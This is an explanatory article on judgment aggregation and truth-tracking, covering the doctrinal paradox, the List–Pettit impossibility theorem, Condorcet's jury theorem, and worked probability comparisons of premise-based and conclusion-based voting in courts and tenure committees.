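# Truth-tracking in judgment aggregation: which rules for combining judgments are most likely to reach the correct answer

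## Combining judgments on connected questions

Judgment aggregation is the study of how a group can turn its members' yes-or-no answers on several connected questions into one set of answers for the group. Courts with more than one judge, promotions committees, expert panels and political parties that want a coherent programme all have to do this. Most of the theory is about finding rules that treat the members fairly and never produce a contradiction. When the questions have correct answers, we can also assess a rule by how likely its output is to be correct. A rule that does well by this standard is good at "tracking the truth".

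Truth-tracking makes sense as a standard for judgments but not for preferences. Two legal scholars, Kornhauser and Sager (1986), illustrated the difference in *Unpacking the Court* with two examples. Three children who vote on whether to see a film or play miniature golf express preferences, and none of them can be wrong. Three racing stewards who vote on whether one jockey improperly cut off another make judgments. If the stewards disagree, at least one is mistaken, and the organisers value their votes only as a means of finding the right answer. Kornhauser and Sager therefore proposed authenticity (how faithfully the result reflects what the members want) as the measure for combining preferences, and accuracy as the measure for combining judgments.

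### Three judges and three propositions

Suppose that three judges hear a breach-of-contract case and must decide on three propositions, that is, statements that are either true or false:

- P: the contract forbade a certain action.
- Q: the defendant carried out the action in question.
- R: the defendant is liable for breaking the contract.

Under the law, R holds exactly when P and Q both hold. P and Q are the premises, and R is the conclusion.

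The agenda is the set of propositions the group must judge, here P, Q and R. A judgment set is a complete list of yes-or-no answers to the agenda, whether one judge's or the court's. Judgments are all-or-nothing, so a judge who is 70 per cent confident of Q must still answer yes or no. A judgment set is consistent if all its answers can be true together under the legal rule. There are eight possible judgment sets, but only four are consistent: yes to everything, no to everything, and the two that accept one premise but reject the other premise and the conclusion.

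A profile is the list of all the members' judgment sets. Three judges with four consistent sets to choose from can produce 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 profiles. An aggregator is a rule that turns each profile into a collective judgment set, or into several if there are ties. The most obvious aggregator, a majority vote on each proposition separately, fails on the following profile.

| Proposition | Judge 1 | Judge 2 | Judge 3 | Majority |
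|---|---|---|---|---|
| P (contract forbade it) | yes | yes | no | yes |
| Q (defendant did it) | yes | no | yes | yes |
| R (defendant is liable) | yes | no | no | no |

The court holds, by two votes to one on each question, that the contract forbade the action, that the defendant did it, and that the defendant is not liable. These rulings are inconsistent with one another, even though each judge's own views are consistent.

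### The discursive dilemma

The inconsistency arises because different majorities accept P and Q, as the philosopher Philip Pettit explained in *Deliberative Democracy and the Discursive Dilemma* (2001). Judges 1 and 2 accept P and judges 1 and 3 accept Q, but only judge 1 accepts both, so only judge 1 accepts the conclusion. In a group of any size, this happens exactly when more than half of the members accept P, more than half accept Q, and fewer than half accept both, a condition the political theorist Christian List set out in *Complex Collective Decisions and the Probability of Collective Inconsistencies* (2002).

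With three judges, 6 of the 64 profiles meet this condition, namely the one in the table and its rearrangements among the judges. If every judge is equally likely to hold any of the four consistent sets, the probability of inconsistency is about 0.094. List calculated that under the same assumption it rises towards 0.25 in large groups. The limit is 0.25 because each premise wins a majority about half the time and both win about a quarter of the time, while the conclusion, which only one member in four accepts on average, almost never wins. Small departures from equal likelihood change the probability a good deal. When members hold "both premises", "P only" and "Q only" with probability 0.33 each, the probability of inconsistency is 0.98 in a group of 51.

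Kornhauser and Sager's 1986 article contains a version of the problem about a criminal appeal with two possible grounds for reversal. One judge accepts only the first ground, another accepts only the second, and the third accepts neither. Two of the three judges would reverse the conviction, but voting on each ground separately upholds it because each ground has only one supporter. Kornhauser named the problem the "doctrinal paradox" in 1992, and the contract case appeared in his and Sager's *The One and the Many* in 1993. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief Merging and Judgment Aggregation* traces structurally similar problems to Poisson in 1837 and to the Italian legal theorist Vacca in 1921.

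Pettit showed that the problem also arises outside the courtroom. A worker-owned company deciding whether to give up a pay rise for a safety measure can fall into the same pattern if its members first ask whether the danger is serious and whether the measure would work. Pettit preferred the name "discursive dilemma" because the example depends only on a group's wish to judge on the basis of reasons, not on legal doctrine. List and Pettit (2002) then built the first formal model of the general problem in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*.

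Writers often use "doctrinal paradox" and "discursive dilemma" interchangeably, though Mongin (2012) insists that they name distinct problems. In the legal literature, the paradox is that voting on the premises and voting on the conclusion can lead to opposite verdicts. List and Pettit see a deeper problem, which is that majority voting on every proposition can give a group an inconsistent set of judgments even when each member is consistent. Most of the later theory developed from this inconsistency. The conflict between verdicts is more directly relevant to accuracy, since one of the two verdicts on the conclusion has to be wrong.

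### The List–Pettit impossibility theorem

List and Pettit proved that no rule can keep the attractive features of majority voting and avoid the inconsistency if the agenda contains two logically independent propositions, their conjunction, and the negations of all three. On such an agenda, no rule can at once accept every profile of consistent judgment sets, always return a complete and consistent set, give all members equal weight (anonymity), and decide every proposition in the same way from the votes on that proposition alone (systematicity).

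The three-judge example shows why. In the table, P has two supporters, Q has two, and "not R" has two. Anonymity means that only the number of supporters matters, and systematicity means that the same number must lead to the same result for each proposition. So the aggregator must accept all three or reject all three. If it accepts them, the court affirms both premises and denies the conclusion that follows from them. If it rejects them, the court affirms R while denying P and Q, which is also inconsistent. The argument extends to any larger odd number of judges by adding pairs in which one judge says yes to P, Q and R and the other says no to all three. With an even number, a tied vote on R would require the same result for R and "not R".

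A group has to give up at least one of these conditions, and List and Pettit went through the options. It can let one person decide, which sacrifices anonymity. It can adopt only what everyone accepts, which keeps its judgments consistent but usually leaves many propositions undecided. Majority voting is also safe for an odd number of members if they can stand in a line so that the supporters of each proposition are all to one side of its opponents, because the member in the middle then agrees with the majority on everything. In most cases, the most practical option is to give up systematicity and treat some propositions differently from others.

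These conditions concern equal treatment and logical form. Knowing whether an aggregator satisfies any of the fairness conditions is not enough to determine how often it is right. Kornhauser and Sager had already remarked, about similar conditions in the theory of preferences, that if one judge were infallible, a dictatorship by that judge would be desirable.

### Premise-based and conclusion-based procedures

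Most of the attention has gone to two procedures that treat the premises and the conclusion differently. In the premise-based procedure, the group votes by majority on each premise and deduces the conclusion from the results. In the conclusion-based procedure, it votes by majority on the conclusion only.

On the three-judge table, the two procedures give different verdicts from the same judgments. The premise-based procedure accepts P and Q, each by two votes to one, and R follows, so the defendant is liable. The conclusion-based procedure rejects R by two votes to one, so the defendant is not liable.

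The premise-based procedure can even reach a conclusion that every member rejects. List and Pettit's version of the workplace case has three premises: the danger is serious, the measure is effective, and the members can bear the loss of pay. Each of three workers rejects a different premise, so all three reject the pay sacrifice. But each premise has a majority of two to one, so the procedure imposes the sacrifice.

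That objection is serious on grounds of responsiveness to the members, but the premise-based procedure lets the group give reasons for its verdict. The conclusion-based procedure produces no collective answers on P and Q, so the court can announce its verdict but cannot say which element of the claim failed. Pettit argued that deliberative democrats, who want groups to decide by public reasoning, should where possible apply the discipline of reason to the group as a whole, as the premise-based procedure does. Kornhauser and Sager preferred to let the court choose. They proposed that the judges take a "metavote" on which method to use, after discussing questions such as whether the outcome or its rationale is more important in the case at hand.

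Both procedures also require someone to specify which propositions are the premises. The law does this in the contract case, but elsewhere members may disagree, and List and Pettit pointed out that one person's conclusion may be another's premise. Some aggregation rules don't require premises to be specified. For example, the Hamming median rule chooses the consistent judgment set with the fewest total disagreements with the members' sets.

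None of these considerations settles which verdict on the defendant is more likely to be true. Answering that requires a model of how often individual judges are right, and nearly all the work on the question starts from the same model.

### Condorcet's jury theorem

The Marquis de Condorcet published the basic result in 1785. In it, an odd number n of voters decide by simple majority on a single yes-or-no question that has a correct answer. The theorem assumes that all voters have the same competence p, the probability of judging the question correctly, and that p is greater than 1/2. It also assumes that the voters are independent, meaning that whether one of them is right has no bearing on the probability that another is right. Under these assumptions, the probability that the majority is correct increases with n and tends to 1.

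Kornhauser and Sager pictured each vote as a draw from a bag of marbles, white for a correct judgment and blue for a mistaken one, with white marbles making up the proportion p. Each voter draws one marble and puts it back. The chance that k particular voters draw white and the others draw blue is p^k (1 − p)^(n − k), and there are C(n, k) ways to pick the k voters, where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things out of n. Adding up all the cases in which white marbles form a majority gives the binomial formula:

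Probability of a correct majority = Σ C(n, k) p^k (1 − p)^(n − k), summed over k from (n + 1)/2 to n.

If three independent voters each have competence 0.6, all three are right with probability 0.6³ = 0.216, and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.432. The majority is therefore right with probability 0.648, a modest gain over a single voter's 0.6. This probability rises to 0.683 with five voters, about 0.75 with eleven, and about 0.98 with 101.

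Adding two voters can change the majority's answer only if the existing n voters are split by a single vote. If the correct side leads by one, the new voters make the result wrong when both are wrong, and if the incorrect side leads by one, they make it right when both are right. The net gain in the probability of a correct majority is C(n, (n + 1)/2) × (p(1 − p))^((n + 1)/2) × (2p − 1), which is positive whenever competence p exceeds 1/2. At competence 0.6, going from one voter to three adds 0.24 × 0.2 = 0.048, raising the probability from 0.6 to 0.648.

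When each voter's competence p is above 0.5, the probability that the majority is right approaches 1 as the group grows, by the law of large numbers. The share of voters who are right has an average of p, and its typical deviation from that average, √(p(1 − p)/n), shrinks as n increases. At competence 0.6, the majority errs only if the share falls below 0.5. With three voters the typical deviation is 0.28, so this is common. With 101 voters it is about 0.05, and with 1,001 it is under 0.016, so the share would have to fall by more than six times the typical deviation. When competence is below 0.5, larger groups do worse. At competence 0.4, a majority of three voters is right with probability 0.352, and this probability approaches 0 as the group grows.

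Independence is the assumption that real groups are least likely to meet. Secret ballots do not guarantee it, because voters who never influence one another may still rely on the same evidence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) explains that one can restore independence by considering only cases with the same shared evidence and other common influences, but in some of those cases a convincing witness is lying, and most voters are more likely to be wrong than right. A later theorem by Franz Dietrich and Kai Spiekermann allows for such cases, provided that voters' competence exceeds one half by any given amount at least as often as it falls below one half by that amount. Under this theorem, larger groups are still more reliable, but their reliability no longer approaches certainty. If the shared evidence points the wrong way in one case out of ten and the right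 way in the rest, a court of unlimited size will still be wrong in one case out of ten.

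## What it means for an aggregator to track the truth

Condorcet's theorem concerns a single question, where "the majority is right" has only one meaning. When a group votes on several connected questions, the phrase is ambiguous, because a court, for example, can be right about liability but wrong about the contract. The phrase is also meaningless for questions that have no correct answer, and groups vote on some of those.

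Slavkovik (2016), in *An Introductory Course to Judgment Aggregation*, separates the two kinds of question much as Kornhauser and Sager separated preferences from judgments. A taste for beer with caviar is a subjective judgment, and Slavkovik recommends combining such judgments with aggregators that respect as many of them as possible. Measurement can settle other questions, such as whether an ox weighs 453 kilograms. Slavkovik calls these "value judgments", a confusing label for questions of fact. For these questions, the number of members who agree with the group's answer matters much less, and the best collective answer is the one most likely to be true.

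*Collective intelligence through aggregation* (Dietrich and List, 2026) opens with an example from a 1907 report by the statistician Francis Galton. About 800 visitors to an agricultural fair guessed the weight of an ox. The median guess was 1,207 pounds and the true weight was 1,198, an error of 0.75 per cent, while the average visitor's error was far larger. The median did well because it was close to the true weight, regardless of how many visitors had guessed 1,207.

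Some of the usual fairness conditions also lose their appeal when a question is factual. Slavkovik points out that anonymity makes little sense for a panel on which some experts are known to be better than others. Many real agendas mix matters of taste with factual questions. Someone who consults travel guides about a trip to Sicily may want to know whether the beaches are good and whether hotels cost less than 50 euros a night. Slavkovik thinks it is unclear how a group should handle such agendas.

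### Whether there is a truth to track

Most decisions that interest political theorists are less clear-cut than the weight of an ox. Bovens and Rabinowicz concede in *Democracy and Argument* that there need not be a fact about whether a lecturer deserves tenure or whether a city should build a harbour. In some contexts, the right decision is whatever a legitimate procedure produces. If that were always so, it would be pointless to ask which legitimate procedure is more accurate, because they would all be accurate by definition.

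They reply that people who lose a vote often don't talk this way. These voters accept that the majority was entitled to decide and will abide by the result, but they still say that the decision was wrong. They may mean that it was wrong in light of the group's own goals, rather than bad for them personally. If such complaints can be justified, the decision has a standard of correctness independent of the procedure. "Epistemic democrats", a label that Bovens and Rabinowicz trace to Joshua Cohen, value democracy especially for its capacity to meet such a standard. The idea goes back to Rousseau, who held that voters give their opinion of what the "general will" is rather than report their own preferences.

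The reply is weaker than it may look, because the losers' belief in a correct answer doesn't prove that one exists. Bovens and Rabinowicz are careful to state their conclusion as a conditional. But Kornhauser and Sager observed that a "correct" answer may depend only on shared criteria for settling disputes. People invented the rules of basketball, yet those rules determine the score of a street game at every moment, and a spectator who reports the score can get it wrong. Kornhauser and Sager give a similar answer to the sceptic who thinks that all moral and legal argument rests on arbitrary values. Even if it does, claims of the form "given these values, this follows" are right or wrong for everyone who shares the criteria for evaluating them.

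This seems enough for the contract case, because whether the defendant carried out the action is an ordinary fact, and lawyers share methods for working out what a contract forbids. It is less clearly enough for tenure, where members of a department may disagree about what good research is. In practice, the probability calculations also require a figure for the members' competence, and it is hard to see how anyone could estimate competence at questions whose answers never become known.

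### Majority and unanimity preservation

Slavkovik's advice for subjective questions was to use aggregators that preserve majorities and unanimous agreement. Both properties have exact definitions.

The majority set contains every answer that more than half of the members give. An aggregator is majority-preserving if, whenever the majority set is consistent, it returns exactly the complete and consistent judgment sets that contain the majority set. With an odd number of members, the majority set is complete, so the aggregator must return only that set. With an even number, the majority set may be incomplete. For example, if one of two judges accepts P, Q and R while the other accepts only P, the majority set contains only P, and a majority-preserving aggregator must return both judges' sets as tied results.

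The definition places no requirement on profiles with an inconsistent majority set, such as the three-judge table, so it doesn't rule out the premise-based procedure. That procedure is majority-preserving as long as the number of members is odd and the premises settle the conclusion, because its conclusion can then differ from the majority's only when the majority set is inconsistent.

Unanimity comes in several strengths:

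- **Whole-set unanimity.** If all members submit the same judgment set, the aggregator returns that set and no other.
- **Unanimity preservation.** If all members give the same answer to one question, that answer is in the collective judgment set, however much the members disagree about everything else.
- **Weak and strong versions.** Where an aggregator can return several tied sets, the weak version requires the unanimous answer to be in at least one of them, and the strong version requires it to be in all of them.

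Whole-set unanimity is hard to object to. Unanimity preservation is much stronger, and the premise-based procedure can violate it, as when it imposed a pay sacrifice that all three workers rejected. That case needed three premises, because with only two, any two majorities share at least one member, who must accept the conclusion that the procedure deduces.

A majority-preserving aggregator can also override a unanimous answer. Slavkovik gives an example with a proposition p and three conditionals, each stating that if p is true then at least one of two further propositions is true. All three members accept p. Two of them also accept the three conditionals but never accept the same alternative, and the third member rejects everything except p. Majorities therefore accept p and the conditionals but reject all six alternatives, which is inconsistent. A rule that keeps as many majority answers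 as possible will give up p, the only proposition on which everyone agrees, because keeping p would require giving up at least three other majority answers.

None of these definitions mentions the truth. Whether an aggregator that has the properties is also accurate depends on what counts as accuracy.

### Three targets

A group may care only about reaching the right conclusion. Hartmann and Sprenger (2011), in *Judgment aggregation and the problem of tracking the truth*, describe a city council deciding on a new harbour site. The site qualifies for public funding if and only if there is demand that the existing harbours can't meet and the new harbour would not badly damage the nearby marine reserve. The council believes that there is no such demand and that the reserve would be safe, so it turns the project down. Later it learns that the harbour would have been profitable and would have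 damaged the reserve. The council was wrong about both premises but right about the decision, and Hartmann and Sprenger accept that in this case its errors might not matter.

Alternatively, the group may want its whole judgment set to be correct, so that it is right for the right reasons. Hartmann and Sprenger argue that this is the appropriate target when a group has to justify its decision in public. If an employer rejects an unsuitable applicant for a false reason, the applicant can contest the rejection. A referee who recommends rejecting a weak paper because of an error it doesn't contain may lose the editor's trust. There is also a philosophical reason for this target, which is that we hesitate to call a decision justified if it is correct only because two mistakes cancelled out.

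Such luck is common. Suppose that a single judge has competence 0.6 on each premise, and that P is false and Q is true, so R is false. The judge assesses both premises correctly with probability 0.36, rejects both with probability 0.24, and gets both wrong, accepting P and rejecting Q, with probability 0.16. In all three cases the judge correctly finds the defendant not liable. The probability of a correct verdict is therefore 0.76, and more than half of that comes from faulty reasoning. Such luck is possible only if R is false, because if R is true, both premises are true, and a judge who reaches R by accepting both has made no mistake.

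The remaining target is to have as many correct answers as possible. Dietrich and List distinguish the probability that an entire judgment set is correct from the probability that the answer to a particular question is correct. Summing the second probability over all the questions gives the expected number of correct answers. This target suits a group whose answers will serve many different purposes, such as an expert panel whose readers each look up one figure. It counts every answer equally, which a court might not want, since the defendant cares much more about R than about Q. It can also reward contradictions, because an inconsistent set may contain many answers that are each probably true, even though at least one answer in the set must be wrong.

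### Hartmann and Sprenger's condition

For the target of a fully correct judgment set, Hartmann and Sprenger first state an ideal. An aggregator tracks the truth if, for every consistent judgment set S, it would choose S if S were true. The wording follows the philosopher Robert Nozick, whose 1981 account of truth-tracking has two parts. Applied to aggregators, they are:

- **Stability.** If S were true, the aggregator would choose S.
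- **Sensitivity.** If S were not true, the aggregator would not choose S.

Hartmann and Sprenger's condition requires only stability for every S, and this implies sensitivity. Suppose S is not true. Then some other consistent set is true, because exactly one complete set of answers describes the facts. By the condition, the aggregator chooses that other set, so it does not choose S. The conclusion-based procedure can't meet the condition even with infallible judges, because it gives no answers on the premises.

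With fallible judges, no aggregator that relies on their votes meets it. Three independent judges with competence 0.6 will all be wrong about P with probability 0.4³ = 0.064, and nothing in their votes on P will give the error away. Hartmann and Sprenger therefore add a comparative definition. Aggregator f tracks the truth better than aggregator g if, for every consistent judgment set s,

P(f returns s, given that s is true) ≥ P(g returns s, given that s is true),

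with a strict inequality for at least one s. In the contract case f has to do at least as well as g in each of the four possible situations and better in one of them.

This definition is attractive because it doesn't require anyone to know how probable the four situations are, but it leaves many pairs of aggregators unranked. For example, a rule that ignores the judges and always answers no to P, Q and R is certain to be right when all three propositions are false. No fallible aggregator can match it in that situation, so none can count as better. Hartmann and Sprenger's theorem on the best aggregator therefore covers only "unbiased" rules, which have no built-in leaning towards particular answers.

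### Recognising truths and recognising falsehoods

*The Discursive Dilemma and Public Reason* (List, 2006) makes a related point about single propositions. It also starts from Nozick, but replaces the two "if it were so" conditions with two probabilities. Positive reliability is the probability of judging a proposition true, given that it is true, and negative reliability is the probability of judging it false, given that it is false. The two can differ widely. A medical test that gives every patient a negative result has a negative reliability of 1, but it is useless because its positive reliability is 0.

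A single average can hide this. If a disease affects one person in a thousand, the useless test gives the correct result for 99.9 per cent of people. List makes this objection to Bovens and Rabinowicz, who measure a procedure by its overall probability of a correct verdict. The objection seems right about rare conditions, but the average is still useful, because a court that knows how often claims are sound has good reason to care how often its verdicts will be correct.

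Connected propositions produce this asymmetry even in people who have no bias. In List's example, a person has a positive and negative reliability of 0.65 on each of two premises. If both premises are true, the person accepts both, and hence their conjunction, with probability 0.65² = 0.4225, which is worse than a coin toss. If one premise is true and the other false, the same person correctly rejects the conjunction with probability 0.7725, and if both are false, with probability 0.8775. For a conclusion that needs only one true premise, falsehood is harder to recognise than truth. A group therefore can't apply Condorcet's theorem to votes on the conclusion just because its members are competent on each premise, since they may not be competent on the conclusion.

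Sometimes one kind of error is also worse than the other. List notes that criminal trials often require more than a simple majority to convict, in order to protect the innocent, while legislatures and courts sometimes need only a minority of votes to take up a complaint, so that they don't overlook valid ones.

### What the three-judge table is evidence for

The best verdict for a given set of votes can depend on which of the three targets is used. In the three-judge table, judge 1 accepts P and Q, judge 2 accepts only P, and judge 3 accepts only Q. Suppose that every judge has the same competence c on each premise, whether the premise is true or false, that all errors are independent, and that each judge deduces R from the premises. Suppose also that P and Q are independent and each has a prior probability of 1/2, so each of the four consistent judgment sets has a prior probability of 1/4.

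Two judges accept P and one rejects it. The probability of these three votes is c × c × (1 − c) if P is true and (1 − c) × (1 − c) × c if P is false. Dividing the first by the second gives c/(1 − c). Since the odds were even before the votes, these are now the odds that P is true, so its probability is c. One vote for P cancels the vote against it, which leaves a two-to-one majority providing exactly as much evidence as a single judge's vote.

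This is consistent with the earlier result that a majority of three judges with competence 0.6 is right with probability 0.648, which is an average over unanimous and split votes. When all three judges agree, they are right with probability 0.216/(0.216 + 0.064), or about 0.77. When they split, the majority is right with probability 0.6.

On one question with even prior odds and equally competent judges, the side with more votes is always more likely to be correct, so no other rule is more likely than majority rule to recover the truth (Endriss 2015, in *Computational Social Choice*). The problem is more complicated when one answer depends on several others. By the same calculation, Q has probability c, and since P and Q are independent, both are true with probability c². With competence 0.6, the four possible verdicts compare as follows.

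| Collective judgment set | Probability that the whole set is correct | Probability that the answer on R is correct | Expected number of correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes to P, Q and R | 0.36 | 0.36 | 1.56 |
| Yes to P only | 0.24 | 0.64 | 1.64 |
| Yes to Q only | 0.24 | 0.64 | 1.64 |
| No to all three | 0.16 | 0.64 | 1.44 |

The most likely judgment set is P, Q and R, which is also the output of the premise-based procedure. Yet R is false with probability 0.64, because the other three sets all reject R and are together more probable. A court that wants the best chance of a correct verdict should therefore not find the defendant liable, even though accepting P, Q and R gives it the best chance of being completely right. To maximize the expected number of correct answers, the court should accept just one of the two premises, and it can choose either one. The inconsistent majority set,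 which accepts P and Q and rejects R, has a higher expected number of correct answers, 1.84 out of three, but no chance of being completely right.

The disagreement disappears when the judges are more competent. At competence 0.8, P and Q are both true with probability 0.64, so R is probably true, and the set P, Q and R does best on every target. The best verdict on R changes where c² = 1/2, at a competence of about 0.707. The set with the highest expected number of correct answers changes at a lower competence, about 0.618. A group with competence 0.65 would therefore maximise its expected number of correct answers by accepting R, although R is more likely to be false than true.

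An aggregator's result depends only on the votes, so it is the same for this profile whether the judges' competence is 0.6 or 0.8. The more likely verdict on R differs between these two cases, so no aggregator can return it in both.

The prior probabilities also matter. If each premise has an even chance of being true, R starts at only 1/4, and the votes of judges with competence 0.6 raise it to 0.36. If each premise instead had a prior probability of 0.707, R would start at 1/2, and the same votes from the same judges would raise it to 0.61. The decision can also depend on how bad each kind of error is. If wrongly holding a defendant liable is twice as bad as wrongly letting one off, the court should accept R only if its probability is above 2/3. With even priors on the premises, these votes leave R slightly below that threshold even if the judges have competence 0.8.

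### When a unanimous verdict is probably wrong

Majority support is an imperfect guide to the truth of a conclusion, and unanimous support may be too. Slavkovik uses an example with a different logical rule to question whether a group should always preserve unanimity. In a slightly simpler version, R is true when at least one of three premises is true. Each of three members accepts a different premise, rejects the other two, and therefore accepts R.

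| | Premise 1 | Premise 2 | Premise 3 | R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Member 1 | yes | no | no | yes |
| Member 2 | no | yes | no | yes |
| Member 3 | no | no | yes | yes |
| Majority | no | no | no | yes |

Every member accepts R, so an aggregator that preserves unanimity must accept it too. The premise-based procedure rejects each of the three premises by two votes to one, and so rejects R.

Under the same assumptions as before, with each premise as likely to be true as false, a premise rejected by two votes to one is false with probability c. R is false only if all three premises are false, which has probability c³. At competence 0.7 this probability is 0.343, so the unanimous verdict is probably right. At competence 0.8 it is 0.512, so the verdict is more likely to be wrong than right. The dividing line is the cube root of one half, about 0.794. Oddly, we should distrust the unanimous verdict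 of the more competent group, because the better the members are, the more weight we should give to two out of three rejecting each premise.

Slavkovik's original example has a fourth premise, which all the members reject. Including it hardly changes the answer. At competence 0.8, the probability that R is false becomes 0.504. Larger groups make the problem worse. With five premises and five members who each accept a different one, four members reject each premise, and R is false with probability 0.68 even at competence 0.7.

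Some of these margins are narrow, and they depend on the prior odds. If each of the three premises has an even chance of being true, R has a probability of 0.875 before anyone votes. Even in the group with competence 0.7, where R remains probable, the members' unanimous acceptance of R lowers its probability to 0.657.

Agreement on every question is not always sufficient either. In the contract case, all three judges might accept P, Q and R but have a competence of only 0.55. Each premise is then true with probability 0.646, and both are true with probability 0.417. P, Q and R is still the most likely judgment set, consistent with whole-set unanimity, but R on its own is more likely to be false than true.

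How much this should worry a group depends on what its members agree about. In one of List's examples, all the members of a legislature want to protect a natural habitat, some for its beauty, some for its religious significance, and others for the tourists it attracts or the new drugs its plants might yield. If the reasons express what different people value, there is no error for the calculation to reveal, and the legislature can protect the habitat without agreeing on why. If the reasons are factual claims, and most legislators think each one is false, their unanimity is much less reassuring.

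The calculation also assumes that members have no evidence about R except through the premises. List describes a committee of climate scientists for whom this assumption is false. Each scientist can usually tell whether at least one of several causes of warming is at work, but can seldom identify which one. A majority against each cause is then weak evidence about whether the planet is warming, and the scientists' agreement that it is warming should be accepted.

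## Premise-based against conclusion-based voting

The climate scientists could judge the conclusion better than they could judge any of the premises. The standard comparison of premise-based and conclusion-based voting excludes such people, because it assumes that voters form an opinion on each premise and deduce the conclusion from those opinions. All their evidence about the conclusion therefore comes through the premises.

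Bovens and Rabinowicz compare premise-based and conclusion-based voting using the example of a dean who relies on a vote in a lecturer's department to decide whether to give the lecturer tenure. Let P be the proposition that the lecturer is good enough at teaching, Q that the lecturer is good enough at research, and R that the lecturer deserves tenure, which is true exactly when P and Q are both true. The dean can ask for one vote on R (the conclusion-based procedure) or for separate votes on P and Q (the premise-based procedure). The same analysis appears in Bovens and Rabinowicz (2004), *Voting procedures for complex collective decisions*, and Bovens and Rabinowicz (2006), *Democratic answers to complex questions*.

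### The assumptions

The model has n voters, each with competence p, and makes these assumptions:

- The number of voters is odd, so there are no ties.
- Every voter has the same competence p, above 0.5 and below 1, on teaching and on research.
- Whether one voter is right about a premise has no bearing on whether another voter is right about it.
- The prior probability that a candidate is worthy on teaching is q, and so is the prior probability for research. A school with low standards has a high q.
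- The premises are independent of each other, so good teachers are no more likely than bad ones to be good researchers.
- Competence is the same whether a premise is true or false.
- A voter who is right about teaching is no more likely to be right about research, and the same holds between different voters.

The model also assumes that people vote as they believe. Bovens and Rabinowicz point out that some assumptions can be relaxed, for instance by requiring only that average competence exceeds one half. The last assumption on the list is harder to give up, because much of the difference between the two procedures depends on it.

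### Reliability in the four situations

A candidate may be worthy on both teaching and research, on teaching only, on research only, or on neither. Let M be the probability that a majority of n voters with competence p is right about a single premise, given by Condorcet's formula.

Suppose that the candidate is a good researcher but a poor teacher. The premise-based procedure correctly refuses tenure if the majorities are right about both premises (probability M²), right about teaching but wrong about research (probability M(1 − M)), or wrong about both (probability (1 − M)²). These probabilities add up to 1 − M(1 − M). The procedure wrongly grants tenure only if the majorities are right about research but wrong about teaching.

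For the conclusion-based procedure, the same reasoning, with p in place of M, first gives the probability v that a single voter reaches the right verdict on tenure. Condorcet's formula, with v as the competence, then gives the probability that most voters reach it.

| Situation | Prior probability | Premise-based procedure is right about R | One voter is right about R (v) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worthy on both | q² | M² | p² |
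| Worthy on teaching only | q(1 − q) | 1 − M(1 − M) | 1 − p(1 − p) |
| Worthy on research only | q(1 − q) | 1 − M(1 − M) | 1 − p(1 − p) |
| Worthy on neither | (1 − q)² | 1 − (1 − M)² | 1 − (1 − p)² |

A procedure's overall reliability on the conclusion is the average of its reliability in the four situations, weighted by their prior probabilities. With three voters of competence 0.6 and a prior of 0.5 on each premise, the majority's reliability on each premise, M, is 0.648, and the four situations are equally likely.

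| Situation | Premise-based | Conclusion-based |
|---|---|---|
| Worthy on both | 0.420 | 0.295 |
| Worthy on one only | 0.772 | 0.855 |
| Worthy on neither | 0.876 | 0.931 |
| Average over the four situations | 0.710 | 0.734 |

The conclusion-based procedure is more accurate, though neither procedure does well. Only one candidate in four deserves tenure, so refusing everyone without a vote would be right with probability 0.75. At competence 0.8, both procedures do better than that, and the premise-based procedure becomes the more accurate one. It is right with probability 0.901, compared with 0.891 for the conclusion-based procedure.

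### Right for the right reasons

If the department must be right about the premises as well as the conclusion, the premise-based procedure is never worse than the conclusion-based one. Its probability of success is M² in all four situations, because the majority must be right about both premises in each.

The conclusion-based procedure gives no collective answers on the premises. Bovens and Rabinowicz count it as right for the right reasons when more than half of the voters are each right about both premises. A voter who is right about each premise independently with probability p is right about both with probability p², so Condorcet's formula gives the procedure's probability of success, with p² as each voter's competence. Hartmann and Sprenger criticise Bovens and Rabinowicz's comparison of the premise-based and conclusion-based procedures.

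If more than half of the voters are right about both premises, then a majority is right about each one, so the premise-based procedure gets both right. But it can also get both right without such a majority. If one voter is right about both premises, another only about teaching and a third only about research, two of the three are right about each premise, but only one is right about both. The premise-based procedure therefore succeeds whenever the conclusion-based procedure does, and sometimes when it doesn't.

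This argument compares the procedures profile by profile, so it doesn't require voters to be independent or equally competent. Those assumptions affect only the size of the advantage. The advantage is greater than zero only if profiles like the one just described have some chance of occurring, and they do unless being right about one premise is too strongly correlated with being right about the other.

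With three voters of competence 0.6, the probability is 0.420 under premise-based voting and 0.295 under conclusion-based voting. At competence 0.8, the figures are 0.803 and 0.705. The gap never exceeds about 0.13 for three voters, but it can approach 1 in larger groups.

### How mistakes help the conclusion-based procedure

The conclusion-based procedure grants tenure only if more than half of the voters accept both P and Q. Whenever that happens, each premise also has a majority, so the premise-based procedure grants tenure too. The two results can therefore differ only when the premise-based procedure grants tenure and the conclusion-based procedure denies it. List concludes that the premise-based procedure is at least as reliable when the candidate is worthy, and the conclusion-based procedure is at least as reliable when the candidate is not. List notes that this agrees with results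 Grofman published in 1985.

Conclusion-based voting does better with unworthy candidates because a voter who is wrong about a premise can still be right to reject R. For example, a candidate may be a good researcher but a bad teacher. One voter correctly thinks the research is good and the teaching bad, and rejects R. A second wrongly thinks the reverse, but also rejects R. A third thinks both are good and accepts R. Conclusion-based voting correctly denies tenure by two votes to one. In premise-based voting, the first two voters cancel each other out on each premise, so both premises pass by two votes to one and the candidate wrongly gets tenure.

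The relative reliability of the two procedures on the conclusion therefore depends on how often candidates are worthy and how often the procedures disagree in each situation. Bovens and Rabinowicz found that the premise-based procedure is better over most of the range, but that the conclusion-based procedure does comparatively better as groups get smaller, voters less competent and standards stricter. Smaller, less competent groups make more mistakes, and under stricter standards more of the candidates they misjudge are unworthy.

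### Where the boundary lies

For three voters, one can find the boundary exactly. The procedures then disagree only when one voter accepts both premises, another only P and the third only Q, which is the pattern of the three-judge table. With even priors, the more likely verdict on that table changes at competence 0.707. With a prior of q on each premise, the odds that a premise is true become

q/(1 − q) × p/(1 − p).

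The premise-based verdict is more likely to be correct when these odds exceed 1 + √2, or about 2.41, which is a probability of 0.707 for each premise. This requires a competence above about 0.85 at a strict school where q is 0.3, and above about 0.51 at a lenient one where q is 0.7. If q is above 0.707, three voters of any competence above one half should vote on the premises.

The boundary drops quickly as the group grows. With even priors, it lies at a competence of about 0.59 for eleven voters and about 0.53 for 101. The table gives results for voters with competence 0.6 in groups of increasing size.

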